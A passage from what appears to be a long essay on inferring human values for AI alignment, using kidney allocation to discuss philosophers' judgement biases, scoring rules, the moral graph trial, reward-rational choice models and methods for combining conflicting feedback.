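The requirement of agreement causes more trouble. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and a third can't decide, Rawls says that none of their judgements are considered judgements. By that standard, a 53–47 split over two kidney patients would contain no considered judgements, however carefully everyone had thought. The rule guarantees that the judgements it keeps will look like a consensus, although it doesn't favour any particular conclusion. Rawls's reason is that nobody should be confident in a judgement that competent people dispute. This makes sense when trying to find moral truth, but not when trying to infer one person's considered values.

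Rawls also excludes judgements about hypothetical cases, which would rule out nearly all the research on kidney allocation. Researchers could reasonably drop this exclusion and the requirement of agreement while keeping his conditions on the judge and her circumstances.

### Do moral philosophers judge better?

Moral philosophers might seem to deserve extra weight because their work involves looking for reasons on both sides. Some have defended their use of imaginary cases on these grounds. They accept that wording and order influence ordinary people's judgements, but expect training to protect experts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' judgements to be both different from other people's and less open to irrelevant influences.

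Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with two other groups and found that the order of the cases affected all three groups' judgements about equally. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by the same researchers, looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

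Participants rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 when people judged it first, but 4.2 when they had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into its path. The average therefore crossed the neutral midpoint of 4. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect reduced this effect. The wording of the problem about saving lives also had a large effect on both groups. These are the shares who chose the risky programme in the first such problem they saw:

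| | Wording about lives saved | Wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

With this many participants, the study would probably have detected even a modest advantage for philosophers. The evidence about ethicists is weaker, because only 104 of the philosophers were professors specialising in ethics. When these ethicists saw the case of diverting the trolley first, 26% of them gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 56% when they saw it second. Among the other philosophers, the figure rose only from 42% to 52%. The larger shift among ethicists may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that specialising in ethics makes people less sensitive to the order of the cases. Philosophers who said they had held stable opinions on these problems before the experiment were no less affected.

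One reply is that the philosophers were reasonable, because the two wordings may suggest different facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on both problems, but answers to the second moved towards an even split. Another fair objection is that philosophers spend much longer than 15 seconds on the views they publish. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote influential papers on the trolley problem, to change her ratings with the order of the cases, but they have no evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect shrinks.

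Philosophers do show expertise on other tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that later studies confirmed the order effects. But when Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and lay people for five biases, the ethicists did slightly better than the lay people on some.

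Ethicists' skill with arguments is a reason to have them explain the considerations, but it is not a reason to give them more votes. In a survey about allocating kidneys, an ethicist could set out the reasons for counting waiting time, and participants could then decide which ones they care about. A hospital that gave ethicists extra votes would have to decide which ethicists to ask. If it chose only utilitarians, it would get utilitarian answers, which is the circularity Rawls wanted to avoid.

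People's ratings of moral advice are not a good basis for weights either. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is evidence that readers found GPT-4o's advice convincing, but advice can be convincing because it is well written or matches what people already believe. High ratings therefore don't show that a language model understands people's values better than a philosopher does.

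### Scoring the facts inside a moral case

Some of the questions in a moral case have answers that can be checked. For example, hospital records can show how many years a kidney transplant usually adds to the life of an obese patient. Researchers can ask people such questions and give more weight to those who answer accurately.

If people answer with probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Someone who gives a transplant an 80% chance of lasting five years scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A person whose real belief is *p* but who reports *q* expects a score of

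*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest when *q* = *p*, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't pay.

Factual errors can make people with the same values disagree. Suppose Nadia and Omar both give a weight of 0.8 to each decade of life gained and 0.5 to each dependent. Patient B is obese and has one more dependent than Patient A, but they are otherwise alike. Nadia thinks obesity reduces the benefit of a transplant by ten years, so she favours A by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Omar thinks obesity makes no difference, so he favours B by 0.5. If records showed the real loss was two years, both should favour B, by 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34.

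The best response to Nadia's mistake is to correct it and keep her weights. Giving her fewer votes would also reduce the influence of her values, which were not at fault. This is a serious problem when people who know more of the facts also tend to share a moral outlook. Suppose 20 kidney specialists answer 90% of the medical questions correctly and 80 lay people answer 60% correctly. Under the log-odds weights used to combine answers to factual questions, each specialist counts for 2.2 and each lay person for 0.4, which gives the specialists about 58% of the total weight. If the specialists all think that dependents shouldn't matter, their view will prevail even if every lay person disagrees.

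Even perfect factual knowledge wouldn't settle the question. Two doctors could agree on how long each patient would live and how many children each has, yet disagree about whether having children strengthens a claim to a kidney. Scores on factual questions help us decide whose estimate of the transplant's benefits to trust, but they give no reason to prefer one doctor's view of parents' claims to the other's.

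### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Researchers ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted.

The method's best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 90% of people will agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg but realise that most people don't, and predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% = 86.5%. Only 65% actually say yes, so "no" is more common than people predicted,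 and the method chooses "no".

The method works because people are unsure which of two possibilities is true. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 95% of people would say yes. Since it isn't, only 65% do. People who understand this but are unsure about the capital will predict a share between the two, so the actual share of yes answers falls below the average prediction. The method therefore assumes that answers depend on a shared fact, and that people roughly understand how common each answer would be in either case.

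That assumption is hard to justify for moral questions. Using the method to find out which patient has the stronger claim would require assuming that more people would choose Patient A if A's claim really were stronger, and that people know roughly how many more. Without a shared fact, the method may only reveal which opinions are more common than people expect. Suppose 30% of people think that patients who drink should never receive a kidney. The other 70% predict that only 10% hold this view, and the people who hold it predict 20%. The average prediction is 13%, so the view is surprisingly popular. The result would be the same if the view were a prejudice that people usually kept to themselves.

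Asking for predictions is still useful if the target is a group's values. The answers show what the group thinks, and comparing them with the predictions shows how well its members understand one another. A hospital might learn, for instance, that most patients support a policy that each of them thinks is unpopular.

### The moral graph

Researchers can also let people decide which values deserve more influence, without giving anyone extra votes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a procedure in which participants write down their values and judge which are wiser. The result is the moral graph mentioned earlier in the discussion of value cards.

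A participant first talks to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 in the trial. She chooses a difficult request that someone might make to ChatGPT and says what ChatGPT should consider when responding. The chatbot asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices herself. If she answers with a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, or ask for a story from her own life.

The chatbot then drafts a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list excludes anything that matters only as a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open, and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy belongs on the card. The participant can ask for changes, and the software merges cards that seem to express the same value.

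A language model also describes the contexts in which a value might apply, such as advising someone in distress, so one value can rank above another in one context without ranking above it everywhere.

To compare values, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, someone who wants to instil discipline in a child comes to think that igniting the child's curiosity is a better way to give the child a sense of achievement. Participants say whether the person became wiser, and if a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old value in that context, for example because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

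Finally, PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, gives each value a score. An arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that itself has a high score. Suppose that participants judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A. Each value starts with the same base score, which we can set to 1, and PageRank usually passes on 85% of a value's score along its arrows:

| Value | Calculation | Score |
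|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 + 0.85 × 1 | 1.85 |
| D | 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 | 2.57 |

A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, but D ranks higher because it was judged wiser than A, which was itself judged wiser than B. This assumes that people who think D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B would also think D is wiser than B.

### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do homework, or one about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a value card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers' employer, the Meaning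 Alignment Institute, had earlier reported that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking.

In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position.

The paper describes the second result in three different ways. For example, its summary says that 89% thought the whole graph was fair, while an appendix says that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But someone can accept their value's position as fair without thinking that the winning value is better, just as a losing candidate can accept an election result. Participants also saw only three of the 85 values when they answered. The result shows that most people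 were content with how the process treated their value, which is encouraging on a subject like abortion, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds.

The procedure also removes some disagreement before anyone votes. It treats "abortion is murder" as a slogan and looks for a more personal value behind it, but for many people the claim that abortion kills a person is the central moral issue. In one published interview, a Christian woman began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot turned her answers into a card called "Religious Adherence", saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that her card would not guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians", a restriction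 the card doesn't mention.

GPT-4 may also have influenced the votes, because it wrote stories designed to make each change of values look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to show different participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. If most people approved of both changes, their votes would be evidence about GPT-4's storytelling rather than about which value is wiser. Another problem is that, with three stories per person and at least 100 comparisons, the average comparison received no more than 15 votes, so a majority could easily arise by chance when people were evenly divided.

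Participants were about as likely to approve of cards written for a different question (38.3%) as of cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to be informative about any particular situation.

### Does relevant experience rise to the top?

According to Klingefjord and colleagues, values from people with relevant experience often rise in the ranking even though nobody names the experts in advance. If so, ranking values this way would avoid both Rawls's difficulty in defining competence and a hospital's difficulty in choosing its ethicists.

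The evidence comes from one value for one question. A language model searched the interviews for people who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22% of these conversations, or about 13 people. As the researchers added votes, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

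The evidence so far is too weak to support "often", because one value out of 20 could easily have risen by chance. The researchers don't report whether the other 19 rose or fell, although most of the women with relevant experience had expressed one of those 19. They also don't compare "Informed Autonomy" with values from people who had no such experience. A better test would use many questions, identify the people with relevant experience before anyone votes, and check whether their values finish higher on average than other people's.

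People also disagree about what counts as expertise. A woman who has considered an abortion knows things about the decision that other people don't, but someone who believes that a fetus has the same rights as a child may not think this knowledge settles what she should do. Rawls counted experience as part of competence because it helps a judge understand an interest, but he also expected the judge to understand the competing interests equally well.

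### Work since the trial

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a larger group that includes three of the moral graph's researchers (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that lists of preferences and short written principles leave out the reasons behind people's choices. They present the moral graph as an example of a richer way to represent values. They don't report a new trial, and they describe this kind of approach as still mostly theoretical. They also ask whether the moral graph can work for larger and more diverse populations than the 500 Americans.

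The Meaning Alignment Institute has also released *WiseLLama-8B*, a language model it trained on artificial conversations about difficult questions to follow an explicit representation of values. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to have crowdworkers evaluate a model of this kind, but the project's final report there gives no results. It is therefore unclear whether people would prefer an AI system trained on a moral graph, or whether such a system would make better decisions.

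*AI and My Values* (2026), a study of a different system, gives some reason for caution about inferring values from conversation. A language model inferred people's values from casual chats, and participants then compared the resulting chart with one based on their own answers to an established questionnaire. Without knowing which chart was which, 75% thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. The two charts agreed moderately (correlation about 0.58), and the language model was at a disadvantage on values that had never come up in conversation. A 15-minute interview about one question has the same limitation, so a value card may describe what someone cares about in that case but miss what they would care about in another.

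## Combining judgements with other kinds of evidence

A hospital that has surveyed its doctors about who should receive a kidney could also look at the law, how the doctors allocated past transplants, and when they overruled a computer's recommendation. This evidence could correct errors in the survey, but it also contains errors.

### What else counts as evidence

| Evidence | Example | Typical error |
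|---|---|---|
| Choices with real stakes | A doctor's past decisions about patients | Habit, self-interest and fear of blame also affect them |
| Demonstrations | A doctor allocates a few kidneys to show a system how | They cover few situations, and the doctor may do the task badly |
| Corrections | A doctor replaces the system's choice with another patient | The new choice may be an improvement without being the best |
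| Stops | A doctor switches the system off | They show that something was wrong, but not what would have been right |
| Laws | A ban on considering a patient's race | They reflect political compromise and can be out of date |
| Stated principles | "Treat the sickest first" | They can be vague, or say what sounds good |

Economists have long preferred real choices to survey answers. Most thought that hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do, disqualified surveys (*Combining stated and revealed preferences*, 2025). But this gap isn't always an error in the survey. Stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and intentions as well as the wish to give socially desirable answers (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025). An answer someone gives to look good is an error, but an ideal she fails to live up to may still be one of her considered values.

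Behaviour can be a worse guide to people's values than what they say. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided coins among types of content to show how much they valued each. Their answers matched the news feeds they built for themselves better than they matched feeds designed to maximise engagement. However, both the coins and the homemade feeds were deliberate statements of what they wanted, so someone who exaggerates her interest in foreign news could do so in both.

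People may find it easier to choose than to explain their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's choices in 13 new pairs when given their earlier choices, and 71% when given only their instructions. As few as two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions. Instructions written by an AI system did about as well as the full set of choices, so people's own instructions seem to have done worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words.

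This test favours choices, because it uses people's later choices as the standard. A bias that affects someone's first 13 choices will help to predict the next 13, even if she would disown it. The advantage of choices was also largest among people whose decisions most often departed from the standard theory of rational choice. The experiment shows that a few choices are good for predicting what people will do, but not that they reveal what people would endorse.

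Principles would be excellent evidence if people could state them accurately. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. When the feedback contained no errors, descriptions generally gave the best results. Descriptions resemble principles because they score or compare whole groups of similar situations. But a computer generated these descriptions from the true scores, which people can't consult when they state their principles.

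### Treating all evidence as choices

To combine such different evidence, researchers need to express it in the same terms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people usually choose something good by their own values but sometimes make mistakes. They write about robots, and "reward" is their word for a numerical score of how good an outcome is. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is

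P(*c*) = e^(β*r*(*c*)) / (e^(β*r*(*c*₁)) + e^(β*r*(*c*₂)) + …).

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward from the outcome of option *c*, and the denominator adds up the same term for every option the person had. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best option, as with α in the earlier model of one person's answers. With two options, this is the same as that earlier logistic model.

To infer values from a choice, researchers have to work out what the options were and what each would have led to. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so she chose to have it stop where it was rather than carry on. If a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is spotless, it can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet. Giving an instruction is also a choice. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted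 that would have told it to stand still.

How much we can learn from a choice depends on the options. Suppose a doctor gives a kidney to a patient with three dependents, and the other patients on the list have none but are otherwise alike. If each dependent adds 0.5 to a patient's score and β is 1, she would choose this patient from a list of ten with probability 33%, and from a list of two with probability 82%. If she doesn't care about dependents, the probabilities are 10% and 50%. The likelihood ratio in favour of her caring is 3.3 if she chose from ten patients, but only 1.6 if she chose from two. A researcher who doesn't realise that a blood test had already ruled out eight of the ten will overestimate the evidence that she cares about dependents.

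To combine several pieces of evidence, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities. If the same doctor's choice from ten patients has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and her survey answer has a ratio of 2, together they have a ratio of 6.6. This assumes that the two are independent given her values, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

Combining people's judgements with their decisions also assumes that the same values lie behind both. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit might give a kidney to one patient while judging that another should get it. Researchers can learn about her judgements from her decisions only if they include such motives in their model of how she decides.

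### Estimating the noise in each kind of evidence

Some kinds of evidence contain more mistakes than others. A doctor who compares two patients reliably may do much worse with a list of forty. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier researchers usually gave every kind of evidence the same β, often 1. They tested whether estimating β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops works better.

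They simulated people finding their way across a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had a different value. To calibrate β, they collected five pieces of feedback for each of four known sets of values and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown set of values from five new pieces of feedback. When the simulated people made many mistakes, this worked much better than assuming β was 1, and about as well as knowing the true β.

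Overestimating people's rationality did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a woman's values favour Patient B by 1 point, but she mistakenly chooses Patient A. A researcher is considering whether her values favour A by 1 point instead. If β is 1, her choice supports this wrong conclusion with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If the researcher assumes that β is 5, the ratio is 148, and this one mistake would outweigh four independent pieces of evidence for the truth, each with a ratio of 3.

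If the researcher sets β too low, good evidence counts for less than it should and the estimate stays uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone never makes mistakes, her true values remain among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the researcher assumes. They recommend choosing a β that is too low over one that is too high. But when the researcher combines several kinds of evidence, setting β too low for one kind gives the others too much influence, so the researcher still needs good estimates of β.

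Adjusting β can compensate for some biases but not others. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who paid attention only to the most intense part of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β to demonstrations improved the estimates for the first two biases, but these estimates were often much worse than those from a correct model of the bias. It didn't help with optimism, because at some levels of that bias no amount of random noise could reproduce their behaviour.

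The same paper also reports a study with seven real people, who used deliberately slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the estimates from demonstrations. It made little difference to the estimates from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when an algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Seven people are too few to show how large these benefits usually are.

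Calibration is harder for ethical judgements because nobody knows a doctor's true values in advance. Researchers could ask her to choose as if each dependent were worth five years of life, then count her mistakes. This would show how well she applies a given set of weights, but they would need to repeat questions to find out how much her own opinions waver.

The amount of noise also affects which evidence is worth collecting. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people made many mistakes. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of feedback that contained no mistakes. Demonstrations ruled out the most candidate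 values when there were only five pieces of feedback, while comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited.

Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave values undetermined. If every patient at a hospital has two dependents, no number of its doctors' decisions will reveal how much the doctors care about dependents. A few decisions from a different hospital, or a survey with invented patients, would reveal more.

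### When agreement is strong evidence

Suppose survey respondents, doctors' past decisions and the law all favour patients who have waited longer. How much the decisions and the law add to the survey evidence depends on why all three agree.

Suppose a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, it always gives the right answer, and otherwise its answer is a coin flip. When A is the right answer, the source gives A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. When A is wrong, it gives A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The source's answer of A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 in favour of A being right.

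If three independent sources of this kind all give A, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Starting from even odds, the probability that A is right rises to 96%. But if two of them copied the third, the ratio is still 3 and the probability is only 75%. Researchers often don't know whether sources have copied one another, and even a small chance of it makes a large difference:

| Chance that two sources copied the third | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is right |
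|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 96% |
| 10% | 12 | 92% |
| 50% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 100% | 3 | 75% |

A shared bias can be worse than copying, because adding more sources doesn't overcome it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every source would favour long waits even if this were wrong. The likelihood ratio from their agreement then can't exceed 1 / 0.1 = 10, however many sources there are.

Moral agreement often has a shared cause. Doctors learn to allocate kidneys under the existing law, politicians consult doctors when they change it, and the public hears from both. Three surveys might agree because they all describe one patient as having "waited patiently". Language models might agree because developers trained them on much of the same text. That text also contains the laws and opinions that researchers later compare the models with. Even societies that have never had contact share an evolutionary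 history, which may explain why parents nearly everywhere put their own children before strangers.

Some of these causes are a problem only for certain purposes. If a researcher wants to know what the public values, it doesn't matter that people got their values from a common culture. Agreement that comes from a survey's wording is still misleading, because people might not agree if the question were worded differently. But if the researcher wants to know what is morally true, a common culture does matter, because culture and evolution could have made everyone wrong in the same way.

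### Debunking arguments

Sharon Street developed this worry about evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, because some attitudes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. This would have happened whether or not parents have special duties to their children. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. People would hold a moral belief shaped this way just as often if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence for it.

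David Enoch has defended one reply, that the coincidence has an explanation. If survival is generally good, and evolution favours beliefs that help people survive, then many of those beliefs will be roughly correct. Critics object that this assumes survival is good, a belief evolution would have given us whether or not it was true. Defenders answer that we can't justify our trust in eyesight or memory without relying on them either.

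Another reply is that evolution shaped people's first reactions but doesn't determine what they believe after thinking. William FitzPatrick argues that people can use their general ability to reason to discover moral truths, as they do in mathematics. Opposition to slavery, for instance, spread much too quickly for natural selection to explain. But this doesn't show that reasoning was responsible, because cultural and economic changes may have made people more willing to accept the arguments.

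Some philosophers use debunking selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution explains why people favour their relatives but not why anyone would care equally about everybody, so debunking doesn't undermine impartial concern. Guy Kahane had warned in 2011 that it is difficult to limit debunking to selected beliefs. The belief that suffering is bad also has an obvious evolutionary explanation, and there would be little point in impartial concern for others if their suffering didn't matter.

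I find the reply about reasoning the most promising, but it works only for beliefs that people have examined. It offers little support for the quick answers that most surveys collect.

The argument matters much less for researchers who want to infer human values. Street herself concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, and on that view a value isn't mistaken just because it evolved. Researchers can also tell a person the evolutionary explanation and ask whether she still endorses her judgement. A mother who learns why she puts her children first will probably keep doing so, but someone who learns that he distrusts strangers for similar reasons may decide to correct for it.

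### Witnesses and triangulation

Philosophers have also studied how agreement can support a conclusion when no single source is very reliable. In 1946 C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that their agreement can make the story very probable, because they would be unlikely to all invent the same one.

Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when they could have given many different answers. Suppose each source has a 50% chance of being reliable and giving the right answer, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If there are ten possible answers, a source gives answer A with probability 0.55 if A is right and 0.05 if a particular other answer is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 11, compared with 3 if there are only two possible answers. Three independent sources that all give answer A have a combined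 ratio of 1,331.

Agreement between sources about which of two patients should get a kidney is not very impressive. It would be more striking if a survey, doctors' decisions and interviews all implied that one dependent was worth about six years of life. Even then, a single published guideline that used this figure could explain the agreement.

Agreement can strengthen the case for trusting moral judgements, but only if each judgement already deserves some trust. Laurence BonJour suggested in 1985 that agreement could support a story even if the witnesses had no credibility of their own, but Erik Olsson explains in *Against Coherence* (2005) why this doesn't work for independent witnesses. If each witness is just as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, each likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying them together still gives 1, however many witnesses agree. People who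 make debunking arguments deny that moral judgements deserve any trust to begin with, so pointing out how many people agree doesn't answer them.

Scientists use triangulation, which means checking a result with methods that have different weaknesses. The physicist Jean Perrin used more than a dozen methods to estimate the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, and their rough agreement helped persuade sceptics that atoms exist. William Wimsatt, who wrote an influential account of this kind of reasoning in 1981, warned that the agreement is misleading when the methods share a hidden assumption.

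Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories reach the same conclusions, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. This agreement is weaker evidence for those conclusions than it would be if the theories had been developed independently, because philosophers revised all three to fit many of the same intuitions about cases.

Jonah Schupbach (2018) suggests choosing a next source that would probably give a different result if some rival explanation of the existing agreement were true. If the wording of a survey might explain why people favour long waits, researchers should change the wording. If the current law might explain it, they could ask people in a country with a different rule. If self-interest might explain it, they could ask patients who have only just joined the list. Asking the same public the same question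 again would not rule out any of these explanations.

### When the sources conflict

Different kinds of evidence often disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Perhaps she mentioned toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. Inferring her preferences from what she says will give high confidence that she wants toast, while inferring them from what she eats will give high confidence that she wants cake, and at least one of these conclusions must be wrong.

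Combining pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities can make an estimate worse. Suppose a doctor says that waiting time is very important, but her past decisions suggest that it hardly matters to her. The table gives the probability of each piece of evidence for three possible weights on waiting time, which seemed equally likely beforehand.

| Weight on waiting time | Probability of her statements | Probability of her decisions | Conclusion from multiplying | Conclusion from averaging |
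|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.001 | 8% | 45% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85% | 10% |
| Low | 0.001 | 0.9 | 8% | 45% |

Multiplying makes a medium weight very probable, although each source alone makes it unlikely. That would be correct if the researcher had modelled both sources accurately. But if the participant made her decisions under a hospital rule she disagrees with, those decisions are not evidence of her values, and the weight is probably high. The last column shows the average of what each source implies separately. Averaging makes sense if the researcher thinks one source is misleading but doesn't know which.

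Krasheninnikov and colleagues also spread their uncertainty between the sources, but they do it using simulated behaviour. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts with two existing estimates of a person's values. It picks a random percentage, such as 30%, and simulates decisions of which about 30% follow the first estimate and the rest follow the second. It then finds the single set of values that best explains all the decisions. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible values.

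This avoids a problem with simply adding the two estimates together, which gives more influence to whichever uses larger numbers. It also preserves agreement, so if both estimates lead a household robot to use soap when it washes dishes, every set of values in the range will too. At least in the environment where the simulations take place, acting on any of these sets of values is guaranteed to be, on average, no worse by the person's true values than acting on the worse of the two original estimates. This guarantee is of little use if both estimates are bad.

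A variant of the method allows that each estimate may be wrong about different features. It might combine the first estimate's weight for waiting time with the second's weight for dependents. With eight features, there are 2⁸ = 256 such combinations.

The researchers tested seven ways of combining estimates in a simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it couldn't undo any of these steps. It was designed to avoid steps that would stop it from satisfying some of the possible values later. In one test, one estimate assigned value only to toast, and the other assigned a smaller value only to cake. The sensible choice was to make dough and stop. Adding the estimates always led the agent to make toast. The new method and its variant led to toast least often, but they sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

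Another test shows that no method is best for every kind of error. One estimate strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The original method led the agent to make dough, which is right if the person wants either cake or toast. The variant led the agent to save the flour, which is right if both strong preferences could be mistakes and the person might want pasta.

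These were small tests, with five runs of each, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test how well their method helps an agent decide what to ask. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also criticises the method for needing a lot of computation and being limited to simple environments where a weighted sum can represent the person's values. As with disagreements between people, a hospital could let a system choose between patients when both estimates favour the same one, and ask a doctor when they don't.

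### Recent work on unreliable feedback

Multiplying can still work if there is enough good evidence to compensate for a bad source. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) inferred one set of values from simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, modelling the mistakes in each separately. They then made one kind of feedback less reliable than its model assumed. On two navigation tasks, the system kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. Systems given only the unreliable kind of feedback kept between 10% and 79%.

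Demonstrations were the exception. When they were noisier than the model assumed, the combined system kept only 38% of its performance on one task and 50% on the other, about as little as when all four kinds of feedback were unreliable. Each task had only one demonstration, but the model treats every step as a separate choice, which may have given the demonstration too much influence. The researchers didn't test a bias shared by all four kinds of feedback, and they leave real human feedback for future work.

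More data won't necessarily correct misplaced trust. According to *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a learner who wrongly assumes that an expert is reliable will eventually settle on whatever explanation best fits the expert's behaviour. In some problems that explanation is still true and the learner only takes longer to find it, but in others the learner could become increasingly confident in a false one.

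A system can also respond to disagreement by becoming more cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering a system's confidence in an action when people's ratings of it vary. This method assumes that large errors come with visible uncertainty. If everyone shares the same bias, their ratings will agree and the system won't become more cautious.

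Some methods check whether any of the values under consideration can explain a surprising answer, instead of treating every such answer as noise. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes several of these methods and uses a similar diagnosis to decide which comparisons to ask a person about next. For the doctor who says that waiting time matters but decides as if it doesn't, none of the three weights makes both her statements and her decisions likely, which is a reason to ask her about the hospital's rules before inferring anything about her values.

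If nobody specifies how an AI system should handle such conflicts, its training may determine how it does. When Ellis and Huang repeated their lottery analysis with GPT-5.4, they found that it was less likely than Claude to follow a person's written instructions if these conflicted with her past choices. They think this reflects differences in how the two companies train their models. The same evidence about a person could therefore lead to different decisions, depending on which model she uses.

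## Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

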